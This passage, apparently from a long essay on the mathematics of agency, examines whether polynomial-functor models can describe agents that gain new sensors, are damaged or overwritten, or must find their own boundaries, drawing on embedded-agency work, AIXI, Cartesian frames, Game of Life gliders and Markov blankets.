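|---|---|---|---|
| The robot opens its shutter | Switching modes | None of the three, since only the state changes | All positions and directions |
| The prediction market shifts its trust | Wiring with memory | Updating | The forecasters and the update rule |
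| The network bars a supplier | Wiring with memory | Restructuring | Both suppliers and all 256 wirings |
| The robot fits a second camera | Polynomial tree | Reconstruction | The interface after every possible round |

The second camera adds a variable with four possible values. This meets López-Díaz and Gershenson's formal definition of reconstruction, which requires only that the repertoires before and after the change differ. But they would probably not accept a polynomial tree as the missing mathematics, because it is also a predefined transition system. A modeler can even redescribe the reconstruction as a change within a fixed repertoire by collecting all the repertoires into one, as with the summed interface.

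The distinction also limits the objection, because a model with a fixed repertoire could still describe an agent. For López-Díaz and Gershenson, an agent adjusts its relation to its environment in anticipation of possible futures, using an arrangement of sensors and effectors that it maintains itself. It can do this within an available repertoire. They require reconstruction only for open-endedness, which is a stronger condition than agency.

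Their proposed laboratory test for new possibilities of action doesn't require the experimenter to be surprised either. The organism must acquire a link between sensing and acting that it didn't have before. The link must depend on changes that the organism maintains internally, and it must expand or reorganize what the organism can do while staying viable. It must also reappear in matched trials, so the experimenter can expect it by the second trial. A robot that installs a camera its designer planned could pass, provided the robot itself kept the camera working.

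### Three senses of "fixed in advance"

The premise about polynomial trees can mean that all possible interfaces already exist as mathematical objects, that the modeler can list them all, or that the agent itself represents them all.

The universe of finite sizes contains every finite interface, including one for a robot with a million cameras, so the objection can't be that some sizes are missing. But something can exist mathematically and still be new to the world. Every gene that will ever evolve already exists as a possible sequence, yet evolution still produces new genes. Almost all possible proteins of 200 amino acids will never form. Longo and colleagues point out that the physical universe could not make them all even in 10^39 times its lifetime.

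A modeler can list all finite interfaces in order of size, defined as the number of positions plus the total number of directions. The robot's first interface, [4, 2, 1], has size 10 because it has three positions and seven directions. For every n above zero, there are 2^(n−1) lists of size n. The four of size 3, for example, are [2], [1, 0], [0, 1] and [0, 0, 0]. Starting from the empty list, the modeler reaches [4, 2, 1] within the first 1,024 lists. The two-camera interface, [16, 4, 4, 1], has size 29 and appears within the first 536,870,912.

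Nobody can list all polynomial trees, however. Consider only trees whose interface in each round is either y or 2y, regardless of what has happened so far. Given any list of such trees, we can construct a new one by choosing, for round n, whichever of the two interfaces the nth tree doesn't have in that round. The new tree differs from every listed tree in at least one round, so it isn't on the list. The premise that the framework lists every possibility therefore holds for interfaces but not for complete plans.

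This doesn't answer Longo and colleagues, because physicists can't list all the points in a phase space either. Longo and colleagues care that the symmetries of a phase space allow a finite description of it, even though it is infinite. Polynomial trees also have a finite description, since their definition fits in a sentence or two. Nobody has a comparable definition of all possible organs and their uses.

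A robot modeled by a polynomial tree doesn't itself represent the tree. Before it fits its second camera, neither of its two states encodes the interface it will have afterward. An interface can therefore be new to an agent even though the modeler planned it. Smithe's meta-agent differs from the robot because each change of structure is one of its available actions.

Whether a modeler foresees something depends partly on the modeler. Suppose one biologist had modeled lungfish before swim bladders evolved and another models the same ancient fish today. The second can include swim bladders, though the fish haven't changed. Longo and colleagues could reply that no biologist, however capable, could have included swim bladders beforehand. They could add that the second biologist knows only the path evolution took, while a polynomial tree also needs an interface for everything that could have happened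 instead.

### Three inputs, but of what?

A universe can contain every size without specifying what the inputs mean. The interface y^3 has three inputs, but it doesn't specify whether they are smells or colors. Spivak uses one standard set for each size, so a modeler whose inputs are "rose", "smoke" and "mint" has to match them to the elements of the standard three-element set. There are 3! = 6 ways to do this, and none is mathematically preferred. For the robot's interface y^4 + y^2 + y, there are 4! × 2! × 1! = 48 ways to match the images, the arm's reports and the tick to standard elements, and the list [4, 2, 1] doesn't record which one the modeler chose.

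An organ can acquire a new use without changing its interface. Suppose a fish's sac can hold mostly air, mostly water or half of each, and it receives one of two signals from the body. Its interface is 3y^2 whether it serves as a lung or a swim bladder. The two uses differ in how the rest of the fish responds to the sac. A polynomial model would represent this as different wiring or as a change in the other systems.

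This suggests that wiring could give the inputs the meaning they lack. Three inputs are smells if they come from a system whose outputs depend on chemicals in the air. But that system's outputs are also elements of a standard set, so we can ask what they mean too. Eventually the modeler has to say what the outermost system represents.

Every mathematical model needs a dictionary that says what its symbols stand for. Newton's equations, for example, don't specify that m is mass. Physics seldom needs new entries in its dictionary, because a new electron has the same properties as every other electron. Evolution seems to need entries that the earlier dictionary didn't imply. This is the most convincing form of the objection, and a larger universe would not answer it, because a universe supplies only sizes.

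A model can still be useful when it is wrong about what its inputs represent. Suppose the robot's arm solders a piece of scrap metal to a connector that can carry sixteen signals, and the metal responds to damp air. The robot now has a humidity sensor that nobody planned. If the modeler expected a camera and put y^16 at that node of the tree, the model still has the right number of inputs and can still specify how the robot responds to each of them, but it can't predict that the robot will behave differently when it rains.

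### Languages for making new links

Computer scientists have designed formalisms for systems that create new connections. One is the π-calculus, which Robin Milner, Joachim Parrow and David Walker published in 1992. Its processes communicate through named channels, and the messages they send are names of channels.

Suppose a workshop and the robot share a channel w, while a camera sends images on a channel c that the robot doesn't know. The workshop is ready to send the name c on w and then continue as P. The robot is ready to receive a name x on w and then continue as Q. When they run side by side, written with a vertical bar, the following step occurs:

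w̄⟨c⟩.P | w(x).Q → P | Q[c/x].

Q[c/x] is Q with c in place of x. If Q listens on channel x, the robot listens to the camera after the substitution. Processes can also create fresh names, so the number of links has no upper limit. Fontana and Buss point out that a single π-calculus expression can describe the entire contents of their reactor at a given moment.

Graph rewriting represents a system as a network of labeled nodes, with rules that replace one small pattern with another. A rule might connect a robot to any unattached camera, or replace a cell with two connected cells. If every cell divides in each round, one cell becomes 1,024 after ten rounds.

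Both languages have a fixed grammar. If the π-calculus draws its names from an ordinary infinite list, we can list all its expressions by length. We can also list all finite graphs with a given set of labels. A fresh channel name is new to the processes that use it, but it was already in the supply of names. If the objection is about existence or listing, it therefore applies equally to the π-calculus, graph rewriting and Fontana and Buss's reactor, and gives no reason to prefer any of them to polynomial trees.

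The π-calculus, graph rewriting and polynomial trees differ in how much the modeler has to specify. In the π-calculus, one substitution rule covers every name that a process might receive. A graph rule applies wherever its pattern occurs. A polynomial tree has no such general rule unless the modeler supplies one. But a polynomial shows exactly how many inputs a system can receive at each moment, which is harder to read from a π-calculus expression.

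### A model with an open end

A model with no stated set of possibilities would avoid the objection, but nobody could use it to calculate what happens next, because that requires some account of what could happen. Longo and colleagues accept this and give up on equations for evolution. They instead explain its course by identifying what caused a difference, such as a mutation, and what made the result possible. This approach can explain the swim bladder after it has evolved but can't predict the next organ.

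A complete mathematics of reconstruction would face the same difficulty. It would specify which repertoires of variables could follow which others, so a critic could object that it had fixed them in advance. The demand can be met if each new repertoire only has to follow from the structure of the old one, as K₁ follows from K. Fontana and Buss's reactor already does this for λ-expressions, though they stress that these are very different from real molecules.

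Another option is a model that explicitly covers only some of the possibilities. Longo and colleagues describe a precedent in quantum mechanics. When physicists know only part of a system's state space, they add a "leakage term" for the chance that the system ends up in the unknown part. This works because the term affects the known part in a determined way, and evolution has no equivalent of that effect.

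A polynomial tree can at least mark where the modeler's knowledge ends. The robot's arm could report "something else happened" as well as success or failure, which changes the first interface to y^4 + y^3 + y. The new report would lead to the interface 1, where the robot and everything beside it stop. Someone would then examine the robot and write a new tree. The new possibility would come from the robot's physical surroundings, but the person who examined the robot would add it to the model.

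López-Díaz and Gershenson propose "neomachines", physically constructed systems that partly produce and revise their own means of sensing and acting. Such a machine could acquire a sensor that its designer never considered, as the robot did with the scrap metal. Anyone modeling the machine afterward would still have to find out what the sensor detects.

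## Can these models describe an agent whose own workings are overwritten?

The scrap-metal sensor surprised the robot's modeler, but its signals still came in through a connector, and the robot's controller still determined the response. The short circuit, the third of the robot's four changes, instead altered how the robot responded to images it could already receive. It happened when the arm slipped and touched the circuit board.

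Demski and Garrabrant treat exposure to such changes as part of being an embedded agent. The agent is made of parts, so it can improve itself by changing them, but other things can change them too. It therefore has to reason about itself as one more physical system. It also isn't given a function from its actions to their results. A theorist can define a decision problem and compare how different agents do in it, but only after dividing the universe into an agent and everything else, with a place where each agent can be inserted. Demski and Garrabrant consider making that division most of the work, and an agent inside the world can't observe the division.

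A polynomial interface gives the shape of such a hole. Any of the 484 two-state systems on y^4 + y^2 + y fits the hole with that interface, and the wiring around it is the same whichever one the designer inserts. The short circuit changes the system in the hole during the run, by a route the interface doesn't include.

### The anvil

The standard illustration is Yudkowsky's prediction, quoted in *Anvil Problem*, that AIXI would eventually drop an anvil on its own head "just to see what happens". AIXI weighs every computable environment that could be producing its observations and rewards, then takes the action with the highest expected reward. This calculation assumes that AIXI will keep choosing the best action at every later step. A falling anvil cannot change how AIXI chooses in any of the environments it considers.

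More sensors would not help, because according to *The Problem with AIXI*, AIXI could learn to predict the output of a sensor pointed at its own memory cells and still be confident that bodily damage will never corrupt its memories. The same page reports a remedy from Hutter, in which a human watches AIXI and lowers its rewards as it starts to lift the anvil. This might well keep AIXI away from anvils, but AIXI would learn only that lifting them lowers its reward. Its trainers would have to teach it a similar enough lesson for every other kind of fatal accident.

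Another idea is to let the agent's outputs change its source code. *Failures of an embodied AIXI* considers this for AIXItl, a version of AIXI with limits on computing time and program length, and objects that the result is no longer AIXItl. A reply on the same page points out that the agent would still be AIXItl for one step. It would then probably replace itself with something useless, because it starts without a good model of self-modification.

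*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) concludes that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences of modifying itself and judges them by its current goals. AIXI does not anticipate those consequences when it picks up the anvil.

All of this concerns what an agent believes about damage. Whether a modeler can describe the damage is a separate question, because an anvil can crush a robot that has no beliefs.

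### The argument from a fixed rule

A critic of polynomial models can argue that they have no room for the short circuit at all:

1. Anything outside a system on p can affect it only as a direction.
2. The function S → p(S), which turns directions into next states, stays the same for the whole run.
3. Therefore, nothing outside the system can alter how it processes its inputs.

Polynomial trees relax the second premise, because the round "fit, short circuit" could lead to a node with the same interface but a different rule. But a single rule with more states can produce the same behavior. The critic can therefore restate the argument for trees, so any reply may as well use the simpler setting without them.

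The conclusion doesn't follow, because "how it processes its inputs" is ambiguous. The phrase can mean the whole function S → p(S), or only the function's values at the states the system is currently using. If part of the state is a program, an input can overwrite that program without changing the function, much as changing the program on a universal Turing machine's tape doesn't change the machine's table of rules.

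The robot illustrates this if we add the direction "short circuit" to the mode for fitting a camera, so that the interface becomes y^4 + y^3 + y. Each of the robot's six states combines one of two programs, "intact" or "damaged", with one of three activities, looking, fitting or resting with the shutter closed. The intact program closes the shutter against glare and tries to fit a camera in darkness. The damaged program swaps these two reactions. To keep the table small, we assume the robot goes back to its old camera even after a successful fitting.

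| Current state | Input | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Intact, looking | Light on one side | Intact, looking |
| Intact, looking | Light on both sides | Intact, shut |
| Intact, looking | Darkness | Intact, fitting |
| Intact, fitting | Success or failure | Intact, looking |
| Intact, fitting | **Short circuit** | **Damaged, looking** |
| Intact, shut | Tick | Intact, looking |
| Damaged, looking | Light on one side | Damaged, looking |
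| Damaged, looking | Light on both sides | Damaged, fitting |
| Damaged, looking | Darkness | Damaged, shut |
| Damaged, fitting | Success, failure or short circuit | Damaged, looking |
| Damaged, shut | Tick | Damaged, looking |

Suppose the robot starts intact and looking, then receives darkness, a short circuit and darkness again. It responds to the first darkness by trying to fit a camera and to the second by closing its shutter. The short circuit has overwritten the robot's response to darkness without changing any row of the table.

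The same method covers much deeper changes. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) puts everything changeable about an agent into its state, so one step can replace its program, the interpreter that runs the program, or the test by which the agent evaluates itself. The rule for taking steps remains fixed, but the agent doesn't have to keep any particular method of self-improvement. The critic's second premise is therefore true, but it rules out far less than the critic supposes.

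### Inputs that nobody senses

The reply stretches the idea of a direction, because the polynomial treats suffering a short circuit as the same kind of direction as seeing darkness. The robot's other directions are images, reports and ticks, which all reach the controller as inputs. The short circuit gives the controller no information. It changes the robot's state, but neither program checks which of the two is running, so the robot can't detect the damage.

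A modeler who wants to tell learning from damage needs more than the function S → p(S), which gives only the actual next state. The definition of a space-embedded agent in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) provides a suitable addition. The environment can modify this agent's program and memory. At each step, the agent's current program outputs a proposed successor, and the environment then produces the actual successor. Damage could be defined as a mismatch between the two. When the arm slips, the robot's program outputs "intact" and the environment returns "damaged".

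The modeler also has to list every route by which damage can arrive. Here polynomials have one advantage, which is that the danger can depend on what the robot is doing. The robot can short-circuit its board only while fitting a camera, so only one exponent goes up. An anvil, on the other hand, can fall in any mode and at the same moment as any ordinary input. Suppose ten components of the board can each fail or survive in any round, independently of one another. There are 2^10 = 1,024 combinations, and the robot's original interface grows from y^4 + y^2 + y to

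y^4096 + y^2048 + y^1024.

Even with its shutter closed, the robot now has 1,024 possible inputs instead of a single tick. If the modeler forgets an eleventh component that can fail, the model can't represent that failure.

These directions let the environment write to the robot's program but not read it, because both programs use the same three positions, which show only whether the robot is looking, fitting or shut. Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* considers environments that can both read and write the agent's program. To make the robot's program readable, the modeler would have to give each program its own positions, which changes the interface to 2y^4 + 2y^3 + 2y. Orseau and Ring point out that when the environment contains the agent's code, every agent has an environment that never rewards it and always rewards the others. No agent can then do as well as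 every other agent in all environments.

No direction on the list can change the robot's rule for looking up the current program and applying it. If a blow could break this rule too, the modeler would have to move it into the state and rely on a deeper rule. Software agents have a similar protected layer. The coding agent in *SelfSearch* (2026) can rewrite its entire repository, including its instructions and tools, but the runtime that executes it stays outside the repository and fixes the language model, the generation settings and the limits on run length. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) treats this kind of split between a learned model and the software around it as a design choice that developers can strengthen or weaken. The runtime is still vulnerable, however, because it runs on a physical machine that a falling anvil could damage.

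### Moving the damage outside

A modeler can also leave the program unchanged and describe the damage as interference with the agent's actions. Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, gives the example of a robot cleaning up a nuclear disaster site, where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its hardware and makes it misbehave. AIXI plans its own actions instead of predicting them, so it would keep going back into those rooms, intending each time to behave properly. Wyeth represents the damage by an action corruption function, which turns the action the agent chose into the one it performs and can depend on everything that has happened so far.

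In polynomial terms, such a function is a wiring with memory from the robot's interface to a copy of the same interface. If the shutter jams shut when the controller chooses "open", the robot is still closed to the outside world, which sends back only a tick. The wiring has to turn this tick into one of the four images the controller can receive, most naturally darkness. If the shutter jams open when the controller chooses "shut", the wiring reduces each incoming image to a tick.

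At the extreme, the wiring can ignore the controller's choices and output whatever the damaged program would have output. Such a wiring exists for this robot because every position has at least one direction to which the wiring can send the incoming signal. Outside observers can't distinguish an intact robot inside this wiring from a robot whose program the short circuit has overwritten. The two descriptions differ only in where the modeler draws the boundary.

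The choice does matter for an agent that tries to learn about its own failures. Wyeth and Hutter designed a variant called hardened AIXI, which recalculates at every step what its past actions should have been. It can then treat any corruption of those actions as a fact about the outside world. A later variant, self-reflective AIXI, predicts its own actions along with its observations. It picks only its current action and doesn't assume it will control later ones, so it can learn that its behavior deteriorates in radioactive rooms.

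Without that assumption, an agent may pass up a good plan because it doubts that it will follow through. Wyeth describes an agent that wants to swim from one island to another but would much rather stay where it is than drown. It swims very well, but it isn't certain that it will choose to swim once it is in the water, so it may never jump in and find out. Wyeth offered a proof that an agent with enough trust in itself acts almost optimally, but has since marked the theorem as broken and doubts that it is true as stated.

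An agent can also reason wrongly about damage to itself. In an example from Demski and Garrabrant, an agent always takes the left-hand path. It believes it would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, in which case many other things would go wrong too. If it goes left for this reason, it has made a mistake, because it has judged the right-hand path by the damage that would have caused it to go right.

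Self-prediction is hard even for an agent whose program stays intact. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter study such an agent, which uses one probability distribution to predict both its actions and what it perceives. They place it in an environment that repeats each action back as a reward of 0 or 1. For some sequences of actions, the probability that the agent assigns to the rewards it has received falls toward zero. These sequences aren't computable, and the agent may never choose one. Rescaling the distribution so that its probabilities sum to one lets the agent learn to predict deterministic environments.

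*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) takes self-prediction further. Its agents form beliefs about whole universes that contain them, including how they learn. The main results concern games. For example, an agent playing a prisoner's dilemma against its own copy can take its own choice as evidence of what the copy will do and cooperate. Unlike AIXI, such an agent has uncertain beliefs about its own program, but the games don't test how it copes when something rewrites that program.

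The most extreme damage leaves no agent to make predictions. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) defines death using probabilities that sum to less than one. If the probabilities of everything an agent might perceive next sum to 0.9, the missing 0.1 is the chance that it never perceives anything again. The polynomial counterpart is a position with no directions. Because a dead agent receives no reward, universal agents avoid death when rewards are positive and seek it when rewards are negative.

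Survival also misleads such agents about danger. Suppose an agent considers it equally likely that its environment is safe and that its environment kills it with probability 0.1 in each round. After it survives ten rounds, its confidence that it is safe rises from 0.5 to 1/(1 + 0.9^10), or about 0.74. The reasoning is sound, but it makes an agent that has survived anvils by luck more confident that they are harmless.

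### When the state includes everything

If each protected layer can break, the modeler can keep moving layers into the state until the state contains the robot's whole physical condition and the update rule is the laws of physics.

Conway's Game of Life shows what such a model looks like. It is a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. A cell is alive at the next step if exactly three of its eight neighbors are alive now, or if it is alive and exactly two of them are. Take a block of 3 × 3 cells as the system. It has 2^9 = 512 states. The surrounding cells can detect only the eight on its rim, so it has 2^8 = 256 positions. Its next state also depends on the 16 cells around it, which can be in 2^16 = 65,536 combinations. The block is therefore a system on the interface

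256y^65536.

This model includes every way the block can be damaged, because the 65,536 directions cover everything that can affect it in one step. But the interface does not distinguish a pattern that brings the block information from one that destroys its contents.

Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, study agents in worlds of this kind. They represent an agent as an automaton with input cells, output cells and an internal state, all simulated by the world's own rule. They prove that the agent is equivalent to an ordinary agent exchanging actions and observations with an environment if its input cells are exactly the outside cells on which its next internal state depends. This condition is close to the critic's first premise, that everything outside affects the system as a direction. The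 condition is demanding for most machines, because heat, radiation and anvils can affect them without passing through their input cells. The 3 × 3 block satisfies it only because every neighboring cell counts as an input.

At this level the critic's conclusion is true only in the sense that nothing can overwrite the laws of physics, which doesn't address the worry about the short circuit. The model also doesn't distinguish the robot's reasoning from the rest of its matter. A glider, a small pattern that travels diagonally across the grid, fits inside the block and has left it completely after 12 steps if nothing gets in its way. If the glider was the agent, the block is still a system on 256y^65536 after the agent has gone.

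Orseau and Ring reach the same point with their space-time-embedded agents, which the environment not only modifies but also computes. They define the value of a history of agent contents π₁, π₂ and so on as

V(π_{<t}) = Σ_{π_t} ρ(π_t | π_{<t}) [γ_t u(π_{1:t}) + V(π_{1:t})].

Here ρ gives the probability that the environment produces the contents π_t next, u scores the history, and γ_t sets how much step t counts. Orseau and Ring's formula for space-embedded agents has a separate factor for the probabilities of the agent's own choices, but this formula includes them in ρ. Orseau and Ring accept the implication that only those who write the initial program make genuine choices, and that even they are part of the environment. They add that the boundary between agent and environment may blur as soon as the two interact. After that, π_t may be only a window onto whichever part of the environment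 u evaluates.

Others who want a theory of embedded agents have criticized this proposal. Demski and Garrabrant object that it measures an agent's intelligence from the standpoint of a superintelligent designer who selects an agent and places it in the world, whereas an embedded agent can't step outside the world to think. Wyeth and Hutter grant that it seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but doubt that a theory of intelligence with so few assumptions is useful. Both criticisms also apply to a polynomial model whose state is the robot's entire body, because the modeler looks at the robot from outside and the same kind of model would describe a falling rock just as well.

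In Orseau and Ring's example, the agent is a region of cells in the Game of Life, and one pattern within it is its "heart". The function u equals 1 while the heart survives and 0 once it is gone, so the best initial program is the one that keeps gliders from destroying the heart for as long as possible. The coalgebra S → p(S) has no counterpart to u, so a modeler who wants to say that the short circuit damaged the robot's reasoning, and not just some of its atoms, has to specify which atoms do the reasoning.

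## Where does the boundary come from if nobody draws it?

In its fourth change, the robot moved one bit of its memory to an external drive. The modeler can treat the drive as part of the robot or as part of the environment. A polynomial model gives no reason to prefer either, because it starts from systems that the modeler has already separated and named.

Gliders in Conway's Game of Life are a simpler case of the same problem. The rules are short and completely known, and they concern only single cells and their neighbors. If a glider has a boundary, that boundary has to come from somewhere other than the list of boxes.

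### A glider among fixed boxes

Each cell of the grid is a system with the interface 2y^256. It outputs "alive" or "dead" and receives the states of its eight neighbors, which have 2^8 = 256 possible combinations. If the grid has 10 × 10 cells and wraps around at the edges, the tensor product of all the cells is 2^100 · y^(2^800), and a single map from it to y sends each cell's output to its neighbors. This wiring never changes and no cell gains or loses an input, yet the model predicts everything that can happen on the grid.

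A glider consists of five live cells. *Recursive Distinctioning* (2016) describes how it regains its form after four steps, one cell away diagonally. At each step, two of its live cells die and two dead cells come alive. From the eighth step on, it has none of the live cells it started with. On a large grid, a modeler could draw one box around every cell the glider visits, but a box that holds it for 400 steps needs 406 cells, and only five are alive at any step.

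Biehl (2017), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, explains why even a changing list of cells is not enough. He argues that a definition of agents must not rule out anything that living things do. He notes that living things, like gliders, have several parts, exchange those parts over time, and differ from one possible history to another. A list such as "these five cells now, those five at the next step" allows for the first two but not the third, because the list stays the same even in histories where the glider goes elsewhere or never exists. Biehl therefore treats an entity as a pattern, meaning particular cells at particular times with particular values.

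This definition allows far too many candidates. Over ten generations of the 100-cell grid, a pattern can require each of the 1,000 cell states to be alive, require it to be dead, or leave it open, so there are 3^1000 patterns. Almost none of them resemble a glider, so a further principle is needed to pick out those that do.

### Patterns that produce themselves

One candidate principle is autopoiesis, the idea of the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela that a living system continually produces itself. *Evolution of Autopoiesis and Multicellularity in the Game of Life* (2020) discusses their two conditions. The closure condition requires a network of processes that keep one another going. The boundary condition requires those processes to generate and maintain the system's spatial boundary, which must also help make them possible. Randall Beer found that gliders in the Game of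 Life meet both conditions, but that a block, a square of four live cells that never changes, meets them too. Autopoiesis might therefore identify things with boundaries of their own, but it doesn't distinguish the agents among them.

Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul (2024), in *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles*, work out the glider's case in full. They treat each 3 × 3 neighborhood as a process whose product is the next state of its central cell. They then trace which products make which further processes possible. The result is a network of 352 processes and 5,912 links. Thirty-two processes produce only "waste" that the glider leaves behind, and the others form a closed loop.

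Beer and colleagues recover the glider's sixteen configurations (two forms in four orientations and two mirror images) from this network alone. They also sort the surroundings a glider can survive into six classes by their effect on it. Most surroundings destroy the glider. A 78-cell region containing a glider and its near surroundings has about 1.44 × 10^17 possible states with a glider at the center, and only about one in 786 of those still has a glider at the next step.

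Beer and colleagues don't use polynomials, but their analysis comes close to supplying one. Let the sixteen configurations be positions. Let the directions at each be the classes of surroundings that the glider can survive there, plus one direction for everything that destroys it. The rules of the grid treat all orientations and mirror images alike, so the number of directions depends only on the glider's form. If the two forms have a and b survivable classes, the interface is

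8y^(a+1) + 8y^(b+1).

After the fatal direction, a polynomial tree could continue with y forever, as it did for the dead stem cell. A modeler would still have to record where the glider is and specify how it exchanges cells with the rest of the grid. But the inputs in this interface come from the physics of the grid, unlike those in any of the robot's interfaces.

The observer still makes two choices. First, Beer's method starts by following a glider across an empty grid, so the observer has already decided what to follow. Biehl notes that Beer never gives a general formal definition of which structures count as entities. Second, Beer and colleagues count a glider as dead if anything disrupts its organization at all. They acknowledge that the limits of its viability would change if it could survive by reassembling itself immediately.

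Biehl proposes a criterion that doesn't require knowing what to look for. A pattern is an entity if each of its parts makes the others more probable. The test divides the probability of the whole pattern by the product of its parts' probabilities, and the ratio must exceed 1 for every possible way of splitting the pattern into parts. If two halves each have probability 0.1 and the whole has probability 0.05, the ratio is 0.05/0.01 = 5, so each half makes the other five times more probable. The live cells of a glider over four steps form a 20-element pattern, which can be split in more than 51 trillion ways. Biehl calculates his entities only for systems of two variables and says that larger systems would require substantial approximations.

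*Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns* (Biehl and Polani, 2017) defines what entities do and perceive once somebody has chosen a set of them. This is difficult because the rules of the grid already determine everything that happens, so the paper compares possible histories. An entity acts if a different entity could have occupied the same cells in the same surroundings and would have continued differently, so that the surroundings alone could not predict what came next. An entity perceives the class of surroundings it is in, where two surroundings belong to the same class if they have the same effect on its future.

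Biehl and Polani distinguish value actions, in which the two entities occupy the same cells at the next step but with different values, from extent actions, in which they occupy different cells. An extent action is perhaps the most literal way for an agent to change its own boundary, since the alternatives differ in which parts of the world belong to the agent. Biehl and Polani leave open whether agents capable of extent actions can do more than agents limited to value actions.

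### Cartesian frames

A different approach gives up the search for a boundary in the world. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, start from a set W of possible worlds. A Cartesian frame over W is a triple (A, E, ·), where A is the agent's set of options and E is the set of states its environment can be in. The operation · assigns a world a · e to each option a and environment e. In the example from *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, the agent decides whether to carry an umbrella and the environment decides whether it rains:

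| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | w₁ | w₂ |
| No umbrella | w₃ | w₄ |

The agent controls a set of worlds if it has one option that guarantees a world in the set and another that guarantees a world outside it. Here it controls {w₁, w₂}, the set of worlds with an umbrella, and the complement of that set. It can't observe the weather, because neither of its options depends on the weather. It could if we added the options "carry an umbrella only if it rains" and "carry one only if it's sunny". In general, an agent can observe whether it rains if, for any two of its options, it has an option that gives the same result as the first when it rains and the same result as the second when it's sunny. An input is something the agent's choice can depend on, and the frame needs no separate channel for it.

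The same four worlds fit into a two-by-two table in six essentially different ways. In one, the agent chooses the weather and the environment chooses the umbrella. In another, the agent chooses whether the umbrella matches the weather. All six satisfy the definition of a frame equally well.

Garrabrant's full theory also has operations for redrawing the line between agent and environment. *Externalizing* moves part of the agent's choice into the environment, and *internalizing* moves part of the environment into the agent. The external drive example illustrates externalizing. Suppose the robot chooses which bit to store and whether to open its shutter, while the environment is light or dark. The agent then has four options and the environment has two states, which makes eight worlds.

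To externalize the bit, we group the robot's options by the bit they store and let the environment choose the group. The environment now has four states, one for each combination of bit and light level. The agent chooses whether to open the shutter for each bit, which gives it four rules: always open, always shut, open only for 1, and open only for 0. The eight worlds are the same as before, but the robot now observes the bit instead of controlling it. According to a theorem in *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, no agent can both control and observe the same fact in the same frame, provided the environment has at least one possible state. Whether the robot controls or observes the stored bit therefore depends on where we draw the boundary between the robot and its environment.

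One objection is that the modeler supplies W, A and E. Garrabrant and colleagues can answer part of this. Given a function from detailed worlds to coarser ones, they can translate any frame on the detailed worlds into a frame on the coarser ones, so the modeler isn't tied to a single level of description. But the translation needs a frame to start from. On the 100-cell grid, W could contain the 2^100 histories, one for each starting state, A the 2^9 possible starting contents of a 3 × 3 block, and E the 2^91 possible starting contents of the other cells. If the agent chooses a glider, the frame covers that glider's whole future without any moving boundary. But the frame also covers everything else that follows from the block, and the modeler still has to choose the block.

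A frame also can't yet supply a polynomial interface, because each of its options covers the agent's whole history at once and there is no sequence of positions and directions. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* describes much of the theory as an attempt to get from such a table of complete strategies to a game with moves in order. A polynomial tree is very similar to such a game, so success would bring the two theories close together, but it wouldn't determine which frame to start from.

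### Blankets for things that move

Markov blankets might choose the line for us. With z for the variables inside, s for those outside and b for the blanket, the inside and outside must be independent given the blanket:

p(s, z | b) = p(s | b) p(z | b).

A blanket is thus a statistical fact about a model, and anyone with enough data can test for it.

*Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski* presents the doubts of Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*. Suppose the variables describe small regions of space at particular times, and a blanket is a set of these variables. This works for an agent that stays still or follows a predictable path. But most agents' paths depend partly on what they meet. Even a glider's direction depends on its surroundings, as Beer and colleagues point out. If a glider may continue southeast or turn northeast, then 40 steps later it is in one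 of two places 20 rows apart. A set of variables that surrounds only the first place misses the glider if it turns, and one that surrounds both always includes a place where there is no glider. Finding out which way the glider went doesn't help, because the blanket has to hold in the model before we know the values of its variables.

The argument assumes that a blanket must consist of the model's original variables. A blanket could instead consist of quantities calculated from them, such as the temperature of a person's skin or the states of the cells that touch the glider, wherever the glider is. Such a blanket can move, so the argument rules out only blankets with a fixed location.

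However, this reply requires a procedure for finding the glider before we can calculate the states of the cells around it, and if we had one, we would already know much of what we wanted to learn from the blanket. This isn't quite circular, since someone can know that skin temperature belongs to the blanket without knowing where the skin is. But calculated quantities don't have to fit into a chain of causes the way the original variables do, so it may no longer be clear which parts of the blanket are inputs and which are outputs, a distinction that a polynomial needs. *«Boundaries», Part 3a* tries to preserve this distinction by defining the boundary of a living system as an approximate, *directed* Markov blanket that can change over time.

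Blankets are also too common to identify agents. In the Game of Life, every cell at every moment has a blanket of 42 cell states: the 9 that determine the cell's state, the 9 that it helps determine, and the 24 others that help determine those. So the existence of a blanket doesn't show that it contains a glider, let alone an agent.

### Algorithms that look for moving boundaries

Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, accept that blankets are everywhere and add a principle for choosing among them. Their algorithm tracks many small elements over time and labels each one as part of an object, its boundary or the environment. The labels can change from step to step, but an element can't move from the object to the environment without first being part of the boundary. The algorithm searches for the labeling that gives the simplest accurate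 description of the whole system.

One of their tests was a burning fuse, which they chose because earlier critics had argued that the Markov blanket definition of an object doesn't apply to flames. The algorithm labeled the flame as an object, followed it along the fuse and dropped the label when the flame went out. Some runs gave less sensible answers, such as treating the burned part of the fuse as the object, but these scored worse.

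The results for Newton's cradle, a row of five hanging balls that pass a swing from one end to the other, are harder to interpret because the algorithm found two common solutions. In one, the moving balls are the object, whichever side they are on, and the resting balls are the environment. In the other, the resting balls are the boundary between an object on one side and an environment on the other. Both match ways people see the toy, so even a good criterion for boundaries may leave more than one reasonable answer.

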